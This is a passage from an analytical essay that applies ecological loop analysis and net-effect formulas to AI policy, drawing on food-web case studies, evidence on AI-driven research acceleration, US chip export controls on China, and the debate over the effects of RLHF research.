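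Arguments about AI policy can go wrong in the same way. One person may use "regulation" in a diagram to mean licensing, while another uses it to mean disclosure rules. If their diagrams then disagree about how regulation affects the pace of AI development, we can't tell from that how reliable either diagram is.

### A river in Borneo

In *Predicting the sign of trophic effects*, Fábián (2021) compared loop analysis with a simulation in which individual organisms meet, eat and die at random, at rates based on field data. Fábián applied both methods to six sites along the Kelian River in Borneo, from untouched rainforest to a human settlement. For each site, Fábián reduced one group at a time in the models, such as algae or carnivorous fish, and compared the two methods' predictions of the direction of the effect on every other group.

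The two methods agreed on an average of 29% to 45% of the effects, depending on the site. For a single reduced group, agreement ranged from 8% to 64%. Each effect could be positive, negative or zero, so guessing would get about a third right if the three answers were equally common. By that standard, loop analysis was hardly better than guessing at most sites.

Fábián's definition of zero makes the comparison harder to interpret. An effect counted as zero if it was positive in 40% to 59% of the random draws, but such a split means the direction is unknown, not that there is no effect. Fábián then chose a cut-off for the simulation that produced the same number of zeros. A "disagreement" could therefore be a case in which loop analysis gave no answer and the simulation gave a clear one. To measure how often loop analysis is wrong, an analyst would need to count only the effects for which it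 gives a definite direction.

In the more natural stretches of the river, the two methods agreed more about groups high in the food web, while near people they agreed more about groups low in it. Fábián reasonably suggests trusting a prediction more when both methods support it, but nobody disturbed the real river to test either method's predictions.

### What happened in experiments and in Antarctica

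Attayde and Hansson's experiment with perch did not test a diagram, but it shows how often there is a clear direction to predict. They counted how many effects of the fish still had an uncertain direction, first for all algae and all animal plankton, then for narrower groups:

| Level of detail | Uncertain after 14 days | Uncertain after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Total algae and total animal plankton | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
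| Eight broad groups | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 21 finer groups, mostly genera | 19 of 21 | 16 of 21 |

At the finest level, there was little to check even a perfect diagram's predictions against. The totals were easier to predict but hid differences, since some algae seemed to decline while algae as a whole increased. Similarly, it may be easier to measure whether a law slows the AI industry than whether it slows a particular lab. The industry-wide result would be of little use to someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from one reckless lab.

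Melbourne-Thomas and colleagues compared sign-only models with the observed decline of both Adélie and chinstrap penguins along the West Antarctic Peninsula since the late 1970s. Other researchers had attributed the decline to a shortage of krill, caused by a warming climate, more fishing and the recovery of seals and whales that also eat krill. Melbourne-Thomas and colleagues drew that explanation as a signed graph and applied two presses together, a warmer climate and more krill fishing.

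Adélie and chinstrap penguins both declined in reality. Adélies declined in 90% of the draws, but chinstraps declined in only 26%, so most draws were wrong about chinstraps. In the graph, warming helped chinstraps because they need ice-free water to feed in winter, and this benefit often outweighed the loss of krill. A more detailed graph, with plankton and young krill, gave 92% for Adélies and 55% for chinstraps, and the chinstrap figure is close to an even split.

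When the direct effects of sea ice on both penguins were deleted from the graph, more of the random draws, 84% in all, showed a decline in chinstraps. This better fit is poor evidence for the simpler graph, because biologists have reason to believe the deleted effects are real. Melbourne-Thomas and colleagues conclude that the krill explanation is incomplete. The original graph could also be right, with real effect strengths that few random draws matched.

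### Removing pests from Macquarie Island

Predicting an outcome before it happens is a harder test. One example is Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, where managers eradicated the feral cats, which preyed on seabirds. After the last cats were gone in 2001, rabbit numbers increased and the vegetation changed across the landscape, according to *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*. Releases of a rabbit virus also affected rabbit numbers, so the loss of the cats may not explain the whole increase.

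A chain in which cats eat rabbits and rabbits eat plants gives the right direction for both changes. That chain is easy to draw after the event, but it is difficult to know beforehand which of the many chains on an island will matter.

The next project aimed to remove rabbits, rats and mice together, and this time ecologists published predictions while it was under way. Ben Raymond and colleagues were unsure which species interact, so they combined many sign-only models. They expected tall tussock grass and nesting seabirds to recover, but warned that the mice might survive and that two introduced birds, redpolls and starlings, might multiply. ACAP, an international body that protects albatrosses and petrels, reproduced their summary in *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011).

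According to Pyper's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*, the mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios in which managers targeted all three pests. One reason was that rats seem to keep mouse numbers down in parts of the island, so killing the rats would help the mice. But the project eradicated all three species, and the authorities declared it successful in 2014 (Springer 2016, *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*).

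This neither confirms nor refutes the models, because an outcome that occurs in about half the scenarios is compatible with both success and failure. The result also depended on how thoroughly the managers baited the island, which arrows between species can't represent. Still, the warning was about a specific way the project could fail, and managers could respond by putting more effort into targeting the mice.

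Some of the other predictions would test the models better than others. Removing animals that eat grass and chicks should help grass and seabirds directly, so their recovery would be little evidence of whether the models handle indirect effects well. An increase in redpolls and starlings would be better evidence, because the removal could only cause it indirectly. The peacock bass model described earlier got most directions right, but it used estimated strengths, not just signs.

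### Drawing a diagram of AI development

The evidence from food webs gives no simple rule about removing weak links. Tam and colleagues often got closer to the fuller model by removing them, but Iles and Novak warn that this can make the direction of effects harder to predict. In the small AI model with *e* at 0.5, the delay caused by regulation is the weakest of the six links, at 0.4, so dropping links below 0.45 would remove only that one. Stricter rules would then raise pace in every draw, although they lower it by 0.15 in the full model.

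The deleted link matters because it is a whole route by itself. The competing route through safety research has two stronger links, but their combined strength is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Before deleting a link, an analyst should compare the routes it belongs to with the routes that oppose them. If the strengths are too uncertain to compare, the analyst should keep the link in at least one version of the diagram.

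Building several versions also shows which conclusions depend on a doubtful choice. The next table gives the share of stable draws that support two predictions in four versions of the small AI model, with each strength drawn between 0 and 1. The last version adds the link that was discussed earlier, from new data centres to regulation.

| Version | Stricter rules lower pace | Cutting compute lowers pace |
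|---|---|---|
| All six links | 75% | 100% |
| No delay from regulation | 0% | 100% |
| No effect of safety research on pace | 100% | 100% |
| Data centres also provoke regulation | 76% | 85% |

Averaging the column for stricter rules would be a mistake, because the average of about 63% suggests mild confidence that regulation slows the labs, while the four versions range from certainty that it does to certainty that it doesn't. Reporting all four figures shows that the answer depends on which links exist, so readers should look for evidence about those links before running more draws. The prediction about compute varies much less across the versions, though the last one shows that its 100% depended on an omission.

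An analyst should also separate "the effect is negligible" from "the direction is unknown", which Fábián's categories merge. A policymaker can ignore a side effect that is certain to be tiny, but not one whose draws split evenly between positive and negative, because it might be large and harmful.

All of these tests concern seas, rivers, lakes and islands. Testing a diagram of AI development in the same way would mean publishing it before a policy takes effect, with a list of predicted directions and a date and method for measuring each one. If at least 16 of 20 independent predictions came true, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. But 20 predictions about one law are not independent, because a single wrong link in the diagram could make most of them wrong. A convincing test would need predictions about many separate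 AI policies, and there have been few so far.

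## Does AI development settle into a steady state?

The formula for net effects gives the change that remains after every route has finished acting and the system has reached a steady state. AI development may never reach one. The formula also doesn't give a date on which to check a predicted direction, so anyone who tests the prediction has to choose one.

Ecologists face a similar problem. Hastings et al. (1993), in *Chaos in ecology*, point out that long-run predictions depend on the assumption that communities approach stable equilibria. In a chaotic system, trajectories that start out nearly identical drift apart, so predictions hold only over short periods. Continued growth in AI development would cause problems for the formula even without chaos.

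### Why it might never settle

Compute and capabilities have grown for years, and capabilities now seem to be growing faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks AI can complete alone used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. That raises yearly growth from about threefold to about eightfold, so even the growth rate isn't steady.

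AI also helps to build better AI. If each advance speeds up the next one enough, a small push grows instead of fading.

A new lab adds a row and a column to the community matrix, so a net effect computed from the old matrix leaves it out. A new lab can also change how the existing labs behave, since in several race models the number of competitors determines whether a lab speeds up or slows down.

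Some steps can't be undone, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who downloads them can keep them. Unlike regulation, which fades if nobody supports it, the number of copies doesn't fall on its own, so its self-damping is zero. A government that allowed such releases for a year and then banned them would not get back to where it started, whereas in a stable system the effects of a one-year policy would eventually wear off.

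### How much AI speeds up its own research

In late 2026, two leading labs gave rather different accounts of whether AI development was settling into a steady state. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any of it.

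Claude counts as "leading" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The 26% figure is based on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic collected from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated how automated each one was. The ratings therefore depend on Claude's judgement of its own role.

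We could know exactly who leads the work and still not know how much faster it goes. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because supervising it takes time. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

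In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. But progress also depends on experiments, which need compute and time. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double. Anthropic thinks doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observes, but Redwood Research considers even a 40-fold gain far more than necessary. If progress rises as a fixed power of working speed, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's guess, but only 1.3 times as fast if doubling took a 40-fold gain.

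Google reported less acceleration in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, although AI had automated some components. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

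The October finding and what was said in the November interview can both be true, because AI might improve the models without shortening the whole research process, or the situation might have changed between the two. We can't tell which from the four releases, since a lab can turn one advance into several products.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was not enough to forecast where automated AI research would lead. I don't think the later figures from Anthropic and Google change that conclusion much.

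How much one advance in AI speeds up the next determines whether a steady state exists, and neither company has published a measure of it.

### How self-acceleration can break the formula

The small AI model can show how much depends on this quantity. If each 1% rise in pace brings better AI assistants that add another *s*% to pace, the self-damping of pace falls from 1 to 1 − *s*, and D falls by *s*. The next table shows the effects of a lasting increase in safety funding, using the earlier strengths with *e* at 0.9.

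| *s* | D | Effect on pace according to the formula | What pace does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | +1.70 | Settles 1.70 higher |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | +6.92 | Settles 6.92 higher, but slowly |
| 0.7 | −0.17 | −5.29 | Rises without limit |

In the last row the formula gives the wrong sign. An analyst who used it without checking for stability would report that safety funding slows the labs, when it speeds them up more and more. The steady state disappears when *s* reaches 0.53, or 0.65 if *e* is 0.5.

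Recovery slows before the system reaches that point. The slowest part of the adjustment takes about 4 units of time when *s* is 0 and about 14 when *s* is 0.4. A slow return to normal can therefore be a sign that a system is close to losing its steady state. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) includes the recovery rate among its indicators of resilience. To use this indicator for AI, we would have to observe how quickly investment or progress recovers from several similar shocks, and there may not be enough such shocks to observe.

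Compute could also limit self-acceleration. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI improves itself fully and only compute limits the pace. Progress would then be very fast, but it might follow the growth of compute quite steadily.

### Measuring departures from a growth path

The formula also works under steady growth, as long as departures from the trend fade and the links between them stay the same. An analyst can then ask whether a policy moves the pace of AI above or below its trend, rather than above or below a fixed level. The small model needs almost no changes for this, because its variables are already percentages above or below a usual level.

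Suppose a capability doubles every four months and a chip shortage delays it once by three months. After the delay, the capability grows at its normal pace again but stays about 41% lower than it would have been. The absolute shortfall still doubles every four months, so the effect settles only when measured relative to the trend.

It is difficult to know what the trend would have been without an intervention. Suppose the doubling time would have fallen from seven months to four, but a new law holds it at five. After a year, the capability has grown 5.3-fold. That is less than the eightfold growth expected without the law, but 1.6 times the growth under the old seven-month trend. Anyone who compared the result with the old trend would wrongly conclude that the law had sped AI up.

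The trend may also depend on policy. Anthropic expects its numbers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to shift if labs coordinate on pace. Data from before the labs coordinated would then be a poor baseline for judging anything they did afterward.

### Using shares instead of levels

A share can't exceed 100%, so it may settle even while the total grows explosively. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking several quantities, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. It also covers whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, which is close to what the risk index in the small model measures. With equal weights, and for small changes, L − S is the percentage change in the ratio of pace to safety research. The index doesn't change if pace and safety research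 both double.

Anthropic has published figures showing that safety received about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, as KSL reports. The company called these figures conservative because it classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

A falling share of compute doesn't always mean less safety research. If total compute doubled and the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, safety researchers would have a third more compute than before. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether safety research has to keep up with capabilities or only solve a fixed set of problems. Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort, since safety research often needs less of it than training a leading model does, as IT之家 notes.

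A share may not be steady either. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months. It cannot exceed 100%, but a policy introduced during the rise would act on a system that was still changing quickly.

### Asking for the effect by a given date

The most direct reply is to drop the question of where things end up and ask what a policy will have done by a certain date. If the links stay fixed, the effect after time T of a constant push u is:

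x(T) = A⁻¹(e^(AT) − I)u

Here e^(AT) is a table showing how much a disturbance has spread, grown or faded after time T. In a stable system, e^(AT) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves the usual steady-state result, −A⁻¹u. The new formula also works in an unstable system, provided A has an inverse, but it requires the analyst to know how quickly each variable responds as well as how strongly.

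The effect of stricter rules on pace shows why the date matters. The next table again uses the small model without the extra self-acceleration, and gives the change in pace after a lasting push of +1 on regulation.

| Time since the push began | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2 units | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| 3 units | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| 5 units | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| 10 units | −0.16 | +0.21 |
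| Final level | −0.15 | +0.26 |

With *e* at 0.9, pace falls until the slower route through safety research has built up. It returns to its old level after about 3.5 units of time and keeps rising. If a unit were a year, someone who checked after two years would correctly find that the law had slowed the labs, but would be wrong to expect the slowdown to last.

The first year's data would hardly help to tell the two cases apart, even though their final effects have opposite signs. Pace is down by 0.08 in one and 0.06 in the other, and that difference would be very hard to detect in practice.

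Yodzis likewise argued in 1988 that ecologists can't usefully estimate the long-term effects of a press, such as a continuing release of toxins or a fence that keeps a species out, from short-term observations. His rule of waiting two generations has no obvious equivalent in AI. In the small model, a single variable takes 1 unit of time to respond, but after twice that long the measured effect still has the wrong sign. Feedback makes the whole system slower than any of its parts, and its slowest adjustment takes about 4 units. After twice that long, about 8 units, the effect has the right sign and about two-thirds of its final size.

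The short-run answer may still matter most. Someone who expects the greatest danger within two years has good reason to care more about the −0.07 than the +0.26, and in Gan's race model the value of a month of delay depends on when the delay happens. But it is a mistake to treat evidence about one date as evidence about another.

### A simulation of pausing AI

A simulation can follow a system over time without assuming that it settles. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built one to study policies that limit AI capabilities. They used system dynamics, a method in which quantities grow or shrink at rates that depend on one another.

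Their model has three layers. The first, Reality, contains the technology and the market. It feeds into Perception, which covers present and future harms. Perception feeds into Response, where industry, activists and the public influence regulation. Regulation then affects Reality by limiting the growth of AI.

These layers contain several feedback loops. Advances in capabilities lead to further advances by providing better tools and attracting investment. They also give safety researchers better tools and more advanced models to study, but safety research has to keep up with capabilities for AI systems to stay under control. Advancing capabilities also harm the public and make a loss of control more likely, which leads to public anger and eventually regulation. Activists speed up regulation, while companies with money at stake obstruct it.

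The team's clearest result comes from a much smaller model with only two quantities, a capacity that reinforces its own growth and a limiter that holds it back. The larger the gap between them, the faster the limiter builds up. The outcome depends on the rate at which the gap turns into new limits, divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates:

| Ratio | What capacity does |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Levels off |
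| Exactly 1 | Grows in a straight line |
| Below 1 | Grows exponentially |

Everything else, including the starting capacity, changes only how soon this happens and how high capacity gets.

A simple pair of equations behaves in the same way. Let capacity grow at *p* × gap and the limiter at *q* × gap. The gap then changes at (*p* − *q*) × gap, so it shrinks if *q* is larger than *p*, stays constant if they are equal, and grows exponentially if *q* is smaller. When it shrinks, capacity rises by a further (starting gap)/(*q*/*p* − 1) before it stops, which is one starting gap if *q*/*p* is 2 and ten if it is 1.1. Knowing that growth will level off is not very reassuring when the ratio is close to 1, because AI could become dangerous long before it stops improving.

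These equations also assume that limits last. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 1, a ratio of 2, but the limiter loses 10% of its strength per unit of time, as rules might when public attention moves on. Capacity then no longer levels off. It ends up growing exponentially at about 7% per unit of time, compared with 50% without limits. So a small change in the structure of the equations can determine whether growth stops, even when the ratio is well above 1.

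The AI Safety Camp team had not yet done a sensitivity analysis of their full model, which would test whether its results hold up when its settings vary across reasonable ranges. They cited a lack of time and the limits of their software. Until someone does this analysis, the model's curves are examples of what could happen.

Critics of system dynamics object that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The team replied that they had experienced the opposite, because having to write down a number for each assumption made them notice how many they had never examined. When the simulation produced an implausible result, they went back to the logic behind it. The curves it produced were not their main reason for building it.

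That is a good way to find gaps in an argument, but it makes the model less useful for discovering surprises. Someone who had rejected every implausible result in the small AI model might have thrown out the finding that the campaign for stricter rules leaves fewer of them, even though it follows from the model's assumptions. A modeller should look for a faulty assumption before rejecting a result, and keep the result if there isn't one.

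There are many steps between a harmful incident and a new law, and each one weakens or delays the response. The team therefore thinks that modest transparency laws could matter a great deal if they let governments react much faster to future incidents. This is plausible, though it depends on governments wanting to react.

### Predictions that don't need a steady state

When no two routes from an intervention to an outcome conflict, the direction of the effect is the same at every date. In the monotone system of pace, compute and haste, this is true even if the system is unstable. A lasting push for caution then still leaves pace lower than it would otherwise have been, and the difference keeps growing. The links can change in strength over time as long as their signs stay the same.

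When routes conflict, the shortest one determines the first effect. In the small model, the delay from regulation starts out as −*d*T²/2, while the longer route through safety research starts out as *ef*T³/6. For small enough T, the squared term is larger in size than the cubed term, whatever the strengths are. An analyst can therefore predict from the diagram alone that stricter rules will slow the labs at first. How long the slowdown lasts depends on the strengths and on how quickly each variable responds. A real route with more links could act sooner if its links were much faster.

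An analyst predicting which of two conflicting routes will have the larger effect by a particular year must estimate how strong each one is and how quickly it acts. A forecast for 2028 requires the links to stay roughly the same only until 2028, which is easier to defend than assuming they will never change. The hardest prediction to defend is that a policy with strong opposing effects will permanently help or permanently harm, because it depends on both the size of those effects and AI development eventually reaching a steady state.

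## What past interventions in AI show

Few AI policies have been in place long enough for anyone to check whether they helped or harmed. American controls on chip exports to China are an exception, because they began in October 2022 and people published opposing predictions about them that month. The evidence on two older developments is thinner. Safety researchers helped create the training method behind modern chatbots, and people worried about AI helped found three of the leading labs. Critics blame both for speeding AI up.

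### Opposing predictions about chip exports

The October 2022 rules required a US licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials told sellers to expect a refusal. Critics predicted that this would hurt Chinese data-centre companies at first but help China later. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China. If it had to leave, Chinese chip designers would win its customers and could use the revenue to catch up.

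Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, answered this argument in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. He called the reasoning sound but said the critics had considered only part of the policy. The rules also kept Chinese designers of advanced AI chips from using foreign factories, and restricted the machines and components China would need to build its own. So even a Chinese designer with plenty of customers would have nobody to make its best chips. Allen therefore expected the performance gap to grow "as the world advances and China remains stuck behind".

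Allen and the critics agreed that China would lose compute at first. They disagreed about whether the loss of imports would strengthen Chinese chip makers over time.

### Compute in China

China has kept building AI data centres under the controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the growth of a site that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The site's computing power was equivalent to 19,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026.

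Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that this is still only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to estimate the number of chips. The result is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites also isn't the same as comparing two countries, although they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

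*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

These figures don't show how much compute China would have had without the controls, but they allow a rough test. Suppose every AI chip Huawei makes in 2026 exists only because of the controls. The controls have then given China extra compute equal to about 4% of Nvidia's output. China still ends up with less compute overall if the purchases the controls block add up to more than that.

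Export controls on AI chips very probably leave China with less computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If an H200 counts as one H100, three million of them would equal about four times Huawei's output for the year. This comparison leaves out smaller Chinese chip makers, and nobody knows exactly how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, but the margin is wide enough that neither should change the conclusion.

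Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, so they can use more compute than China contains. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* that the US moved to restrict this too on 16 November 2026.

### More Chinese chips

The critics were right that Chinese chip making would grow. By 2026 Huawei was making over a million AI chips a year and spending more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked *The New York Times* to pass on his thanks to Donald Trump, whose first administration had tried to cut the company off. In 2022 it would have been reasonable to conclude that export controls had crippled Huawei's chip business because, according to CSIS, earlier US restrictions had forced its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years.

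Ren has an obvious interest in presenting the sanctions as a failure. Some of this growth would also have happened anyway, because Huawei had already announced plans for an all-Chinese supply chain before the October 2022 rules. But Chinese customers would have had much less reason to buy Huawei's weaker chips if they could still have bought Nvidia's best.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation. Companies affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But governments tend to target the companies they think most capable, and those companies might have increased their research anyway. Filing more patents also doesn't show that a company can manufacture a competitive chip.

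The effect on DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, changed over time. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Western hardware still handled most of the lab's output, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The announcement concerns running a finished model for users and doesn't show that DeepSeek can train its best models on Huawei chips.

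Memory may follow a similar course. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production increases. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period. The shortage that limits Huawei most would therefore change, and a study of the controls would find China catching up if it measured only memory.

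### A forecast that came true

Allen's prediction about chip performance has held up well. Before October 2022, Chinese companies such as Biren and Cambricon were perhaps a year behind Nvidia in design quality, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Huawei's best chip of 2026 delivers half the performance of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind. The two estimates cover different companies and measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

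The prediction could easily have been wrong. Critics had argued that new customers would give Chinese designers a path to competitive performance, but four years later the designers have not reached it.

The controls probably also helped widen the gap. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC would need advanced lithography machines to match TSMC, but the US restricts their sale to China, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. Nvidia might have pulled ahead without the controls, though probably not by as much, since Chinese designers could then have used TSMC as well.

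Allen got one step wrong, expecting the US to leave its performance limits unchanged while the rest of the world advanced. The US added restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* how it then stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The limits on chip sales were therefore not the constant push that the press formula assumes. Allen's prediction of the direction still held, largely because China still couldn't buy the best manufacturing equipment.

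### Efficient models and who uses them

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling China powerful chips with slower connections. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Tencent used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. Gupta, Walker and Reddie argue in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that efficiency gains like Tencent's had eroded the advantage the controls gave the US.

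It is hard to say how much of this efficiency the controls caused. A lab that can't buy enough chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently, but so does any lab with a large electricity bill. Gupta and colleagues treat Tencent's result as an example of broader gains across machine learning. DeepSeek's early models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the H800 was a powerful chip.

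In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the US kept its lead in compute. The US did keep that lead, but the forecast about models seems to have been too early. A joint report published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is short and covers only one field, but it means China was still behind there.

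The committees instead attribute the progress to major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their capabilities. If copying explains most of the progress, the narrow gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show that a chip shortage made Chinese labs more inventive, because they could have copied American models even if there had been no controls.

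American companies now use Chinese models too. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb's assistant and the company's guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks one of them would take six months to replace. The committees attribute this demand to low prices, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise the models, and say state support helps Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

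Chip controls do little to prevent this use, because Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States. The controls may have encouraged it, since a lab with too few chips to serve customers abroad has an extra reason to publish its model and let those customers supply the hardware. But low prices alone could explain the demand, so it is unclear whether the controls increased or reduced this use.

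The effects of the controls therefore differ by variable, and they don't always match the change since 2022:

| Variable | Change since 2022 | Probable effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in China | Up | Down |
| Performance of the best Chinese chips relative to Nvidia's | Down | Down |
| Number of AI chips made by Huawei | Up | Up |
| Efficiency of Chinese models | Up | Up, by an unknown amount |
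| Use of Chinese models by American companies | Up | Unclear |

Compute in China is the easiest outcome to misread, because it has grown a great deal under the export controls but would almost certainly have grown more without them.

The restrictions' effect on the danger from AI is harder to judge. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a forum post written soon after the rules appeared, asked how they would affect the risk of several kinds of global catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead can point to the loss of compute as a benefit, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly everywhere has reason to worry about what Chinese labs do with their efficiency gains. DeepSeek has openly licensed the code it uses to run its model on Huawei's chips, and that code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so improvements prompted by scarcity could speed up American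 labs as well.

### Training on human feedback

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is about the link from safety research to pace, labeled *e* in the small AI model. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, reviewed its effects in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). When he began, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected simple versions to have serious problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good and a system might behave well only until it can do damage. But he thought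 researchers would take those problems more seriously once they had a working system to study. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same components.

Christiano's critics argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, which attracts money and brings dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had mattered little to revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed it as its commercial value grew. If labs had avoided it, he said, the public would have underestimated AI for longer, then reacted more abruptly when its abilities became obvious. He thought this later catch-up would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

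Christiano also estimated the size of the harm, which people who defend or attack a safety project rarely do. In a footnote he later added to the post, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

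Christiano's post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, appeared on LessWrong about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought ChatGPT's success refuted the claim that RLHF wasn't commercially important. In the comments, he credited RLHF with most of that success and guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

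Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka replied that money attracted by ChatGPT was probably three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general AI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate gives three to ten weeks.

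They were also estimating different effects, since Christiano's few days are for his own work and the weeks are for ChatGPT. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by four weeks, half of its success came from RLHF, and a quarter of RLHF's contribution would not have happened without Christiano's work. His share would then be 28 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 3.5 days. Someone could therefore accept a fairly large effect for ChatGPT and still agree with Christiano's estimate.

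Commenters looked for evidence of how much RLHF contributed by comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, with its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which was not. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI seems to have trained the older model on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. That is a simpler form of human feedback, so the comparison can't show how much human feedback as a whole contributed. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

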